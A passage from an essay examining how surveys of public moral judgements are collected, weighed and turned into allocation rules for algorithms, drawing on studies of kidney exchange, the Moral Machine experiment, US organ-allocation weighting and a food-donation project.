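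The researchers split participants at the median twice, once by the stability of their answers and once by the stability of the models fitted to successive sessions. The 147 people who were stable on both counts started with fairly simple models and relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. Another 55 gave unstable answers although their fitted models hardly changed, and they used many attributes throughout. The 153 people who were unstable on both counts kept changing how much weight they gave to each attribute.

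Respondents who use fewer attributes over time may be getting tired, in which case their early answers, given with more care, are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what matters to them by making the choices, in which case their later answers are the more considered ones. Keswani and colleagues show that a record of choices is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Keswani and colleagues list several existing techniques for handling unstable answers. Some give more weight to recent answers, which suits genuine changes of mind, and others are built to withstand random errors. They tested none of these, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. They did test how well ordinary models predict the choices of people whose answers are unstable. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were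 unstable on both counts than for people who were stable on both. Much of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict an answer that the respondent might as easily have given the other way, so the gap does not by itself show that the models had learned the wrong values. In three of four tests, the error rate for the least stable group also rose as time passed after training, which is more worrying for a system that will run for years.

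Interviews offer some support for asking respondents for their reasons. The 20 people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* had to explain aloud their choices between kidney patients, and while doing so four changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then realised that they might indicate quality of life after the transplant. In a record of choices alone, this change of mind would look like an inconsistency.

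### Consistent people who look inconsistent

The same interviews suggest that some apparent noise comes from the model of how respondents judge, not from the respondents themselves. Many projects assume that people add up a patient's attributes, each with a fixed weight. Several interviewees described awarding points in roughly this way, but half of the 20 treated an attribute in a way that fixed weights cannot reproduce, such as by applying a threshold.

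One interviewee cared whether a patient had any children, but not whether there were one or two. A model that gives each child a fixed weight can't represent this view, because it must count the step from no children to one as much as the step from one to two. It will make errors even if the person answers consistently. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, having heard that life expectancy on dialysis is five to ten years. Interviewees also ignored small differences, or let one attribute change how much another mattered, for instance by counting dependants only if the patient was young.

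The researchers conclude that designers need a separate model for each person, flexible enough to represent such habits. If-then rules can handle thresholds, but covering every situation might take an unmanageable number of them. Neural networks could fit almost any pattern, but it would be difficult to see why they ranked one patient above another. The interviews show that the problem exists, at least in what people say about their own thinking, but the researchers did not build a better model and compare its predictions.

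### Conflict within one person

A respondent's own values can also conflict. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of someone who wants an out-of-control trolley to spare as many people as possible and also to spare members of their own family. If the choice is between 1,000 strangers and this person's mother, both priorities are strong and neither outweighs the other. A forced choice hides this conflict, and the answer may be arbitrary. They distinguish this from indifference, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Both can make answers unstable, but only the conflict involves something the respondent cares about.

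Pairwise comparisons can also miss values that concern the pattern of decisions rather than any single one, even if people always answer firmly. Suppose a respondent thinks that men and women should receive equal numbers of kidneys over a year. They can't say whether a man or a woman who are otherwise alike should get a kidney without knowing who gets the others. If they choose the man in half of such pairs, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers will give sex no weight. A rule built on that model could then give men 80% of the kidneys, for example by favouring people who work long hours, without contradicting any of their answers about those pairs.

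Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal the strongest values of this kind, even when the analyst knows that respondents might hold them. Collecting more answers, or repeating questions, would not help. They propose asking people directly for their priorities, in text or structured questions, and interpreting the comparisons in light of their answers. They also suggest letting people say they are undecided, which considerably reduced the number of questions needed in their simulations. These results come from mathematics and simulated respondents, so how well real people can state their priorities is still unknown.

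### Wording, context and the choice of attributes

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021) varied the question. Its 747 American respondents each made ten choices between two imaginary people, described by eight attributes such as age, race, criminal record and number of children. Some respondents allocated housing, while others allocated college tuition assistance, a life-saving COVID-19 treatment or device, or relief from mild COVID-19 discomfort.

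Respondents' preferences depended heavily on the service. They gave tuition assistance to 70-year-olds only about 40% of the time, where 50% would mean that age had no effect. They also disfavoured older people for life-saving care, but favoured them for housing and pain relief. A designer who combined the four sets of answers could conclude that age matters little, when it matters a good deal for each service. But whatever the service, respondents favoured people with children and disfavoured people with a history of violent crime.

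Wording mattered less. Hannan and colleagues separately varied two parts of the question for each service. They asked some respondents which outcome was "most fair" and others who should get the service, and they asked some whom to give it to and others whom to take it from. Three of the eight tests were statistically significant, all of them for tuition or pain relief. With eight tests, one marginal result could easily be luck. Only the difference between giving and taking away tuition assistance would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. When the question was about giving, respondents were less inclined to favour people with mental health issues and more inclined to favour people with no criminal record.

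The list of attributes also affects the result. Respondents largely ignored race when the descriptions stated it, but a criminal record counted against people for every service. Hannan and colleagues argue that a system that copied these judgements would still disadvantage Black people, because of racial inequality in American criminal justice. Leaving race out of the descriptions, as the kidney project did, would not prevent this. Before including an attribute, designers need to ask what causes people to differ in it, which they can't learn from the survey answers.

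After the ten choices, respondents rated how important each attribute had been to them. The ratings mostly matched their choices, which is mildly reassuring about the interviews described above. The exception was health, which respondents said had mattered a great deal, especially for life-saving care, but which affected their choices much less. Hannan and colleagues suggest using forced choices to learn what people actually favour and ratings to learn which norms they endorse. They also recommend measuring judgements again for every new service. The reversals over age are good evidence for that advice, but the experiment did not test whether either kind of question leads to a fairer system.

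### Imagined and real consequences

Every answer about kidneys in these studies was hypothetical. For questions about dividing earnings, Hufe and Weishaar found that putting a real person's pay at stake barely changed the answers. On the five questions that everyone answered, the average pay gap between the two people described changed by 8 to 264 dollars. None of these changes was statistically significant, and respondents spent about as long on each question either way. However, only one respondent's choice would count, so each person had little chance of affecting anyone's pay.

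A week later, 44% of the respondents returned and answered three of the questions again, mixed in with new ones. Hufe and Weishaar report a correlation of 0.61 between the original and repeated answers, and conclude that fairness preferences are fairly stable. But that figure pools different questions, so it is partly due to nearly everyone favouring a larger gap in some pairs than in others. The correlation for a single question is a better guide to whether someone who is more egalitarian than average on that question one week will still be so the next, and it was not very high, at between 0.33 and 0.41.

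Real stakes reduced the noise slightly. The pooled correlation was 0.66 for respondents who had originally faced real consequences and 0.55 for the others, though the two groups were almost equal when Hufe and Weishaar calculated a correlation for each person separately. They judge that such a small gain may not be worth the expense. Repeating questions would probably reduce the noise more. If the errors in a person's answers are independent, averaging k answers to a question with retest correlation r raises the correlation to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.37, averaging four answers would raise it to 0.70. Researchers can also repeat questions about who should receive a kidney, where they could hardly give survey respondents' answers real consequences.

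## What authority do the answers have?

Someone can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, so reliability alone does not oblige designers to follow the answers. Designers might be obliged to follow them for two other reasons. The first is that the answers are evidence of what is fair. If most people who consider a case think the younger patient should get the kidney, perhaps that is because it is the fair decision. The second reason, which political philosophers call legitimacy, is that decisions about a public resource should reflect what the public wants, whether or not the public is right.

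An answer can have authority as evidence without having authority as a decision, and the reverse is also possible. A doctor's opinion may be excellent evidence about a prognosis without giving the doctor any right to choose between patients. A town that votes for a badly designed bridge has still legitimately chosen it.

### Testing theories against judgements

Yaari and Bar-Hillel make only the first claim. They hold that a theory of justice, like any other theory, must be tested against evidence, which in this case is people's ethical judgements. In their procedure, researchers first list the properties that a just rule ought to have, such as giving equal shares to people who don't differ in any relevant way. They then check whether any rule has all these properties, work out which rules do, and look at what else those rules imply. If the implications are unacceptable, they revise the list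 and start again, until further changes would do more harm than good. The philosopher John Rawls called this end point reflective equilibrium.

Survey answers are considered last, after the argument for a rule. One respectable argument for the utilitarian rule is that a rational person with an equal chance of turning out to be Jones or Smith would arguably choose the division with the highest total benefit. But in the first needs question this rule gives Jones all the grapefruit, which only 2% of respondents thought just. Yaari and Bar-Hillel say that anyone who defends such a rule needs to explain why it did so badly, though they don't claim to have refuted utilitarianism.

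Yaari and Bar-Hillel concede that at some point we must keep a theory and reject the judgements that conflict with it. In 1984 they thought the study of justice was too far from that point for the problem to be worth discussing. Designers who are about to program a rule can't put the problem off so easily.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel's question about beliefs may be a case where theory should override the most popular answer. That answer equalised two amounts of vitamin that depend on contradictory beliefs, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel doubt that such an equality means anything. If it doesn't, the answer rests on a mistake. But most of the economists, who are trained to distrust such comparisons, chose it too, so anyone who wants to overrule it needs a good argument.

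Rawls wanted to count as evidence only the considered judgements of people who are impartial, know the facts, understand the interests at stake and try to overcome their prejudices. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's applicants were impartial and had the facts, but they were answering in an examination, so they may have looked for a correct solution instead of consulting their sense of justice. Yaari and Bar-Hillel acknowledge this risk, but they found the same pattern of answers among people who volunteered at informal lectures, so the examination setting probably didn't matter much.

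Another difficulty is that reflective equilibrium was originally a method for one person, and people who start from different judgements may end up with different principles. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes a version for public policy. Policymakers start from the public's judgements instead of their own and discard those that seem unreliable, for example because they change with the wording of the question. They then compare the rest with the main ethical theories, without trying to settle which theory is correct. They should give a judgement more weight if several rival theories support it, and reject it if most reasonable theories reject it, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for dealing with a popular judgement that some theories support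 and others reject.

### When agreement is evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person independently has the same chance of choosing the correct one. If that chance is better than one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single person, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. When each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

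The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are usually wrong. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose that on 30% of questions a common prejudice lowers everyone's chance of being right to 40%, while on the others it stays at 60%. On average, people are still right more than half the time, but the majority view among 101 respondents is right only about 69% of the time. Adding respondents cannot raise this above 70%, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on the questions affected by the prejudice.

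A close split is weak evidence of which answer is right. In the inheritance question, 32 of 62 people favoured dividing the estate evenly. Even if each of them independently had a 60% chance of being right, someone who started with no opinion would have reason to think the even division only 2.25 times as likely to be correct as the alternative, because the margin was two votes.

Agreement therefore counts for most among people who are unlikely to share the same bias. For example, the applicants and the economists gave closely matching answers to the first needs question, which makes a mistake peculiar to either group less likely. Savulescu and colleagues note that philosophers often give extra weight to judgements that people in different cultures share, but only if nobody has shown those judgements to be biased. This condition matters because belief in the subordinate role of women was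 once close to universal, so a survey at the time would have found overwhelming agreement.

### Biases that everyone might share

Some philosophers suspect that evolution has given all humans the same moral biases. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the problem with an analogy. In their example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection similarly shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and there is no reason to expect the resulting values to match moral truths.

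If the argument is right, agreement between cultures is much weaker evidence for a fairness judgement than it seems. People with a common ancestry would tend to share the judgement whether or not it was correct, so they wouldn't be the independent judges that Condorcet's theorem requires.

Dale and Saad distinguish arguments against all our moral values from arguments against particular ones. The general arguments are more threatening but arguably less plausible. Accepting one would mean giving up so many beliefs at once that it may be more reasonable to reject the argument, and some critics object that it would also undermine beliefs outside morality. Another reply is that fairness may depend on human attitudes. Nobody worries that history has distorted our beliefs about etiquette, because our attitudes determine what good etiquette is. If fairness is similar, perhaps because it depends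 on what people would accept after careful reflection, surveys measure something much closer to the truth, though they still record the answers people give now rather than those they would give after reflecting.

The narrower arguments are more useful to designers. For example, philosophers have tried to debunk the desire for retribution. Respondents in the study by Hannan and colleagues penalised people with a criminal record whatever service they were allocating. If the philosophers are right, designers should be suspicious of that penalty if it came from a desire to punish. But respondents may have had another reason, such as a worry about how those people would use the service, and their choices don't show which. Dale and Saad point out that a debunking argument can matter even if it is unsound, because someone who thinks it might be right should be less confident in the values it targets.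 In a kidney exchange, this could be a reason to give an attribute less weight instead of removing it.

### Popularity and legitimacy

Debunking arguments do little to weaken the second claim, since citizens keep the right to vote even when someone can explain where their opinions came from. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a liberal democracy, a policy's legitimacy depends on the public having a role in shaping it. If a policy matches public preferences, that is some reason to adopt it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

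Relying on ethical theory instead also has problems. Theories conflict, so policymakers could pick the theory or expert that suits them. Philosophers rely on intuitions too, and there is evidence that theirs also change with the wording of a question. Savulescu and colleagues warn that ignoring the public could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

However, they also note that an unpopular law can be legitimate if the public took part in making it, for instance by electing the legislators. This suggests that legitimacy comes from the process and not from agreement with public opinion. A survey is a fairly weak way of taking part. Respondents don't choose the questions, nobody has appointed them to speak for others, and they can't hold designers to account for what they do with the answers. A survey would do more for a rule's legitimacy if a public body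 commissioned it, published the rule and could later withdraw it.

Majorities can also favour discrimination. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, treats preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave but not as the final standard, because strong support for a discriminatory policy wouldn't make it just. In smaller studies of life-and-death choices that Savulescu and colleagues cite, many respondents favoured compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminated by race, social class or disability. In one study of emergencies, respondents always favoured people without a disability, even when the disability was described as mild.

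Another objection is that preferences leave out the reasons behind them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values. Adding preferences together may therefore not show what is valuable or acceptable. Suppose 55 of 100 respondents choose patient A over patient B, 30 because A is younger and 25 because A has waited longer. The hospital then discovers that it recorded the waiting times wrongly. If it kept only the choices, it cannot tell how many respondents would now choose B. It can also give patient B only the total, not reasons that B could examine and challenge.

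This objection applies with less force to fairness surveys than to the ratings that chatbot developers collect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that developers confuse judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. They want a system's stakeholders to negotiate standards suited to its social role, and they suggest asking people for normative judgements and principles as one method. Yaari and Bar-Hillel took at least a step in that direction by asking respondents which division was just rather than which one they liked, and asking for their reasons as well would be another step.

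The usual reply to the objection about discrimination is to set limits first and use the survey only within them. The limits can come from the law, from ethical theory or, as in the kidney study, partly from respondents' own views about which attributes should count. People may reject an attribute in principle and still let it influence their choices, so limits based on their principles let them overrule their own biases.

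This reply seems right, but it takes some authority away from the survey. Whoever sets the limits has already made part of the decision, and the answers can legitimise only the rest, which may be little if the limits are strict. A German government ethics commission concluded that self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age or gender. If a hospital adopted the same principle when allocating kidneys, it would make no difference how many respondents preferred the 30-year-old to the 70-year-old.

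Savulescu and colleagues think public attitudes should carry more weight where reasonable people disagree about ethics than where there is an ethical consensus. Designers most want help in those cases, but the public may be divided on them too. A bare majority can legitimately settle a question when people have accepted that a vote will decide it, but respondents to an online study have not agreed to that.

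### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known attempt to learn machine ethics from the public is the Moral Machine, the website from which Noothigattu and colleagues took their data. Visitors saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, with different victims in each case. Awad and colleagues published the main results, based on more than 40 million responses, in *Nature* in 2018.

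Awad and colleagues found nine preferences that visitors around the world shared. The strongest were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to save people who obeyed the law, people of high social status, people of a healthy weight, and women. The two weakest were for saving pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car continue on its course. Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest could serve as building blocks for discussions of universal machine ethics, even if policymakers didn't ultimately endorse them.

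The strength of the preferences varied by region. Respondents in a Western group of countries cared more than those in the other groups about saving the larger number. In an Eastern group, mostly in Asia, the preference for the young was weaker than the preference for people who obeyed the law. In a Southern group, mainly Central and South America, the preference for people of high status was nearly as strong as the preference for the young. A designer who wanted to program only the three strongest preferences would therefore have to choose between the global ranking and the local one, and the Moral Machine data can't show which one to use.

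Visitors chose to take part, and men in their 20s and 30s were overrepresented. About 490,000 people answered questions about themselves, and Awad and colleagues found that age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to the preferences and never reversed one. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that the nine preferences are probably genuine global ones. That conclusion may be too strong, because the comparison included only people who had found the website and wanted to answer its questions.

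The results might also have looked less acceptable if the website had asked visitors to choose between ethnic groups, religions or nationalities. Savulescu and colleagues think people would very likely have favoured their own group, and say policymakers should ignore such a preference however strong it is.

Many critics rejected using the results as guidance. *Nature* itself printed a letter by Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) under the title *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. The philosopher John Harris called the work "useless" and thought it outrageous that a sample of individual preferences might decide who lives and dies. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) criticises studying self-driving cars through forced choices between two outcomes. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues against using dilemmas as benchmarks for whether an algorithm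 acts ethically. A benchmark needs correct answers to score against, but counting preferences shows only which answers are popular.

The Moral Machine team replied that they had never meant that what is popular is always right. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they give such data the modest role of telling policymakers more about what their constituents think. This position is sensible and answers much of the criticism, but it also means that we can't decide how to program a car from 40 million responses without a further argument about how to use them.

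Savulescu and colleagues try to supply such an argument by comparing the preferences with three ethical theories. The method gives fairly clear support for saving the larger number, which utilitarians favour, as do contractualists, who ask what people would choose if they didn't know which person in the crash they would be. None of the theories supports favouring women, so policymakers should ignore that preference even though visitors everywhere shared it. The method doesn't settle whether to favour the young. Utilitarians would, and contractualists plausibly would too, but the German commission's principle, which reflects a Kantian concern for equal dignity, forbids it.

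An earlier study by members of the same group shows why it matters what kind of authority designers want the answers to have. About three-quarters of respondents wanted self-driving cars to save the most lives. When asked which car they would buy, they rated a car that protected them and their families 50 out of 100, and one that would sacrifice them 19. Savulescu and colleagues would use evidence about behaviour to correct what people say in surveys. Yaari and Bar-Hillel think there is a strong case for relying on hypothetical answers when studying justice, even if people act differently. They seem to be right about evidence of fairness, since car buyers have an obvious reason to favour themselves. But a government that wants people to accept and live with a rule also needs to know how they will behave.

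### Whom to ask

Designers who want evidence need well-informed respondents who don't all share the same biases, while those who want legitimacy need to hear from the people the decision will govern, whether or not they judge well. AI practitioners are a poor substitute for either group. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), by Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, compared practitioners with a sample that matched the US census. Each person chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. Excluding inattentive respondents left 516 members of the public and 140 practitioners.

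Among the public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often. When a system could not be both fair and accurate, the public was almost evenly split, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness, though this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for politics and demographics.

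The practitioners' politics and demographics explain part of the gap. About 52% described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. The practitioners also rated most values as less important than the public did. Women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the public, while Black people made up 2.2% of the practitioners and 15% of the public. These differences explain about 15% of the lower ratings. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of their profession. The questions were also about AI in general, not about dividing scarce goods. Still, a team that assumed the public shared its priorities would probably have been wrong.

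Jakesch and colleagues stress that we cannot infer what ought to have priority from what respondents say should have it. They suggest instead that guidelines could require practitioners to justify going against a common preference. This is close to what Yaari and Bar-Hillel ask of utilitarians. It gives survey answers limited authority, because designers may overrule them but must explain why.

A sample that matches the population can still miss the people who know most about a decision. Its political makeup can also affect the ratings. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how fair it would be for an algorithm that assists with bail decisions to use each of eight facts about a defendant. Political views had the clearest effect. The average rating rose by 0.24 with each step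 towards conservative on a five-point scale, or about one point from very liberal to very conservative. But people of different political views ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order. A panel with more conservatives would probably let the algorithm use more information, but it would largely agree with a liberal panel about which information to exclude first.

People who had attended a bail hearing gave lower ratings than the others to the use of two of the eight facts, by 0.82 points for juvenile felonies and 0.70 points for juvenile misdemeanours. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people with real experience of a decision should help to govern the algorithms involved in it. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because only about 48 people had attended a hearing, the researchers tested many characteristics against many ratings, and the average difference across all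 eight facts was not statistically significant. The people who had attended a hearing were also not necessarily defendants.

Patients are worth asking about kidney allocation because they know what years of dialysis are like and will have to live with the rule, though each also has an interest in the result. Averaging their answers with everyone else's in a general survey amounts to deciding that their views should have almost no weight. If 10 of 1,000 respondents are patients, the overall percentage would move by only one point even if all ten changed their answers. Designers who want patients' views to count have to survey them separately and decide how much weight to give them.

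## How are survey answers turned into a working allocation rule?

Somebody has to turn survey answers into instructions for an algorithm. Freedman and colleagues did this for kidney exchange, on a small enough scale that we can follow the numbers from the first question to the simulated transplants.

### From attributes to scores

In the first step, 100 online workers imagined that a country was writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each worker named four patient attributes that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories, leaving out anything the American algorithm already considered, such as medical compatibility. Age had the most support, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use came next (53 and 5), followed by general health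 problems unrelated to the kidneys (44 and 9) and having dependants (18 and 5).

Only the top three categories went into the survey. The other five were left out because few people mentioned them, although all eight categories that the researchers list, including criminal record and contribution to society, had more mentions in favour than against. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that they might have found more support for using criminal records if they had asked about them directly. Their instructions also gave age as an example, which probably increased its lead.

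Next, the researchers gave each attribute two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values affect how important each attribute appears, since age would presumably count for less if the patients were 50 and 55.

Three attributes with two values each make eight possible patients. A new group of 289 online workers each judged all 28 pairs, which gave 8,092 comparisons. They took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per pair. Half of them saw the two patients in the opposite order, so that position would not favour either one.

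The table shows how often respondents chose each patient when that patient appeared in a comparison, and each patient's score from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the answers.

| Profile | Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | rare | healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30 | rare | past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 2 | 30 | heavy | healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 5 | 70 | rare | healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
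| 4 | 30 | heavy | past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 7 | 70 | rare | past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 6 | 70 | heavy | healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 8 | 70 | heavy | past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The formula p_i/(p_i + p_j) converts these scores into the predicted probability that a respondent chooses profile i over profile j. The probability is 1/(1 + 0.003), or 0.997, for profile 1 over profile 8, and 0.81 for profile 1 over profile 3. For profile 2 over profile 5 it is only 0.103/(0.103 + 0.070), or 0.60, so the same survey contains near-consensus on some pairs and a fairly even split on others.

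Across the 28 pairs, the model predicts more than 90% agreement on 13 and less than 75% on seven. In five of those seven, the attributes favour different profiles. For example, profile 2 is a young heavy drinker and profile 5 is an old person who hardly drinks, so respondents had to decide whether age or drinking mattered more. Profiles 4 and 7 present the same choice, except that both people have had cancer. The model predicts 60% agreement on each of these two pairs. Actual agreement on individual pairs may differ somewhat from these predictions.

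### Breaking ties

The new matching algorithm first finds Q, the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, regardless of their scores. Among the matchings that reach Q, it then picks the one with the highest total score for the matched patients.

Freedman and colleagues limited the scores to this second stage because they had not asked respondents to weigh different numbers of patients against each other. In one of their examples, a patient of blood type AB has a donor of type O, who can give to anyone. This pair can join either a three-way exchange with two other pairs or a two-way swap with a fourth. The algorithm always chooses the three-way exchange, even if the patient in the fourth pair has profile 1 and the patients in the two other pairs have profile 8.

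Even so, the rule goes beyond what respondents said, because adding up scores means comparing groups of patients, though always groups of equal size. Suppose one matching saves patients with profiles 1 and 8, and another saves two patients with profile 3. The algorithm picks the first matching because its total score is 1.003, compared with 0.472 for the second. The survey gives no reason to think respondents would agree. They might well prefer to help two patients with fairly strong claims rather than one with the strongest claim and one with the weakest.

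To test whether the size of the scores matters in practice, the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 for profile 1 down to 0.993 for profile 8. These numbers reverse the decision in the example, since two patients with profile 3 now total 1.996 and the other two 1.993. In simulations, however, patients with each profile were matched at very similar rates under both sets of numbers. Presumably such conflicts are rare or tend to cancel out.

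This partly answers Freedman and colleagues' own concern that a Bradley–Terry score does not measure how much more one patient matters than another. If only the order has much effect, exaggerated gaps between scores do little harm. It also means that the model was hardly necessary. Every respondent judged every pair, so counting how often people chose each patient (the Borda rule) gives the same order as the fitted scores. A model is more useful when there are too many possible patients for anyone to compare them all.

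But a ranking ignores the size of each majority. The algorithm always picks profile 1 over profile 8, and in a tie between profiles 2 and 5 it also always picks the young heavy drinker, although about 40% of respondents would disagree with that second choice. It could instead choose each patient as often as respondents did, but the researchers did not test this.

### Who gains and who loses

The simulations covered five years of daily matching, with 20 runs for each algorithm. Pairs joined and left the pool each day, and each proposed match had a 50% chance of falling through, to reflect late medical and logistical problems. Both the standard algorithm and the new one matched about 61.7% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched every profile at roughly that rate, while the new one matched profile 1 nearly twice as often as profile 8. The new algorithm used the survey answers to break ties,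 which are common enough for this to change many patients' chances.

The change affected almost only pairs with a type-O patient or a type-AB donor. A type-O patient can accept only a type-O kidney, and only a type-AB patient can accept a kidney from a type-AB donor, so an exchange has more of these pairs than it can match. Among them, patients with high scores were matched much more often than under the standard algorithm, and patients with low scores much less often. Both algorithms matched other pairs at about the same high rate.

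So a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type loses little under the new rule, while one with type O loses a great deal. Respondents judged age, drinking and cancer, but could not have known that their answers would mainly affect people already at a disadvantage. Freedman and colleagues don't say whether this counts for or against prioritising patients. They expect the same pattern with real data and a more thorough survey, which seems reasonable because it comes from the shortage of suitable kidneys, not from the particular scores.

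They are more cautious about the scores themselves, partly because their respondents may not represent the general population. They also say they don't know what mix of people a real exchange should ask. For example, medical training helps people judge a prognosis, but it doesn't obviously help them decide how much a patient's young children should count.

### Weighting exercises for organs in the United States

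An example closer to a real application is the allocation of organs from deceased donors in the United States, for which the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules. Its older rules sort patients into ranked categories with sharp boundaries. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) lists the 68 categories for adult hearts. A patient with the third-highest level of urgency who is 251 nautical miles from the donor ranks below a less urgent patient who is 249 nautical miles away.

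OPTN's alternative is continuous distribution, which OPTN (2020) describes as a composite score that takes all of a patient's characteristics into account. It is already in use for lungs and under consideration for hearts, according to Zilberstein and colleagues. In OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (2022), a rating scale converts each attribute into a number between 0 and 1. A patient's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so someone has to choose the weights.

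To help with this choice, OPTN used the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a method for deriving weights from pairwise comparisons. Participants say which of two attributes is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Unlike the kidney survey, this scale records how strong each preference is.

AHP treats the ratings as ratios. Suppose a participant thinks that medical urgency is twice as important as being hard to match, and that being hard to match is three times as important as living nearby. If they also rate urgency as six times as important as living nearby, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A patient who scores 1.0 for urgency, 0.2 for being hard to match and 0.5 for living nearby gets 0.6 + 0.06 + 0.05, or 0.71. Another who scores 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0 gets 0.58 and ranks second. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the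 method looks for the weights that fit them best.

*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reports the results of the kidney exercise, in which 431 people compared eight attributes over eight weeks. Urgency, meaning that the patient could no longer receive dialysis, came first, and living near the donor hospital came last. Most comparisons produced a clear overall preference, but participants split over whether a child or a former living donor should have priority.

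About 65% of the participants were professionals at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients and 1% belonged to the general public or other groups. Larkin therefore gives two sets of overall weights, one that counts every participant equally and one that counts each of six groups equally. Neither set is neutral, because the first mostly reflects the views of hospital staff and the second counts each member of the smallest group (about four people) dozens of times as much as a hospital professional.

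*Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), a post on a market design blog, expresses concern about taking weights from interested parties. The kidney results only partly support this concern. Distance came last in an exercise dominated by hospital staff, who might have been expected to favour nearby patients because their transplants are easier to arrange. But one participant who argued for hard-to-match patients mentioned being one, and several former donors argued for former donors.

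The participants' comments also contain reasons that weights can't express. Some former donors said they had been promised priority if they ever needed a kidney, and others feared that removing it would discourage people from donating. One participant suggested giving children priority for the best kidneys and former donors priority for the next best. That compromise might satisfy both sides, but a single weight for each group would rule it out. Many participants also wanted distance to count for more when a kidney was lower quality and might not survive a long journey.

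Weights also depend on what participants imagine. Four days into the exercise, OPTN clarified that anyone judging a "very nearby" patient should assume the alternative was a very long flight away. Without this instruction, one person might have compared a short drive with a slightly longer one, and another with a flight across the country. Their ratings would have differed even if they agreed about how much each extra mile should matter.

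The survey results were advice to the kidney committee, which remained responsible for the decision. Larkin warns its members that the exercise is "not a public opinion survey" and tells them to read the comments alongside the ratings. They also had to consider their own priorities and the legal requirements, and have candidate policies simulated before proposing one. In the kidney-exchange study, by contrast, the answers directly determined the order of patients.

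The process has the benefit of exposing weights that nobody chose deliberately. A presentation published by Optum Health Education (2022) describes an analysis that worked backwards from OPTN's earlier lung policy to find its implicit weights. Distance between donor and recipient accounted for 81% of the score, very different from the priorities that the later weighting exercise produced. A committee that avoids surveys still gives every attribute some weight, but may not know what that weight is.

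There is less evidence about the effects. Alcorn reports in a conference abstract that, in initial modelling, the new policies reduced deaths on the waiting list by over a third and placed organs more efficiently. Some of that improvement may come from removing the sharp boundaries, which would help regardless of the weights participants chose.

### One model for each person

The food-donation project *WeBuildAI* gives participants more control over how their answers become a rule. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that need it. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. They often chose whatever was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers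 time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, and the neediest organisations may be further away.

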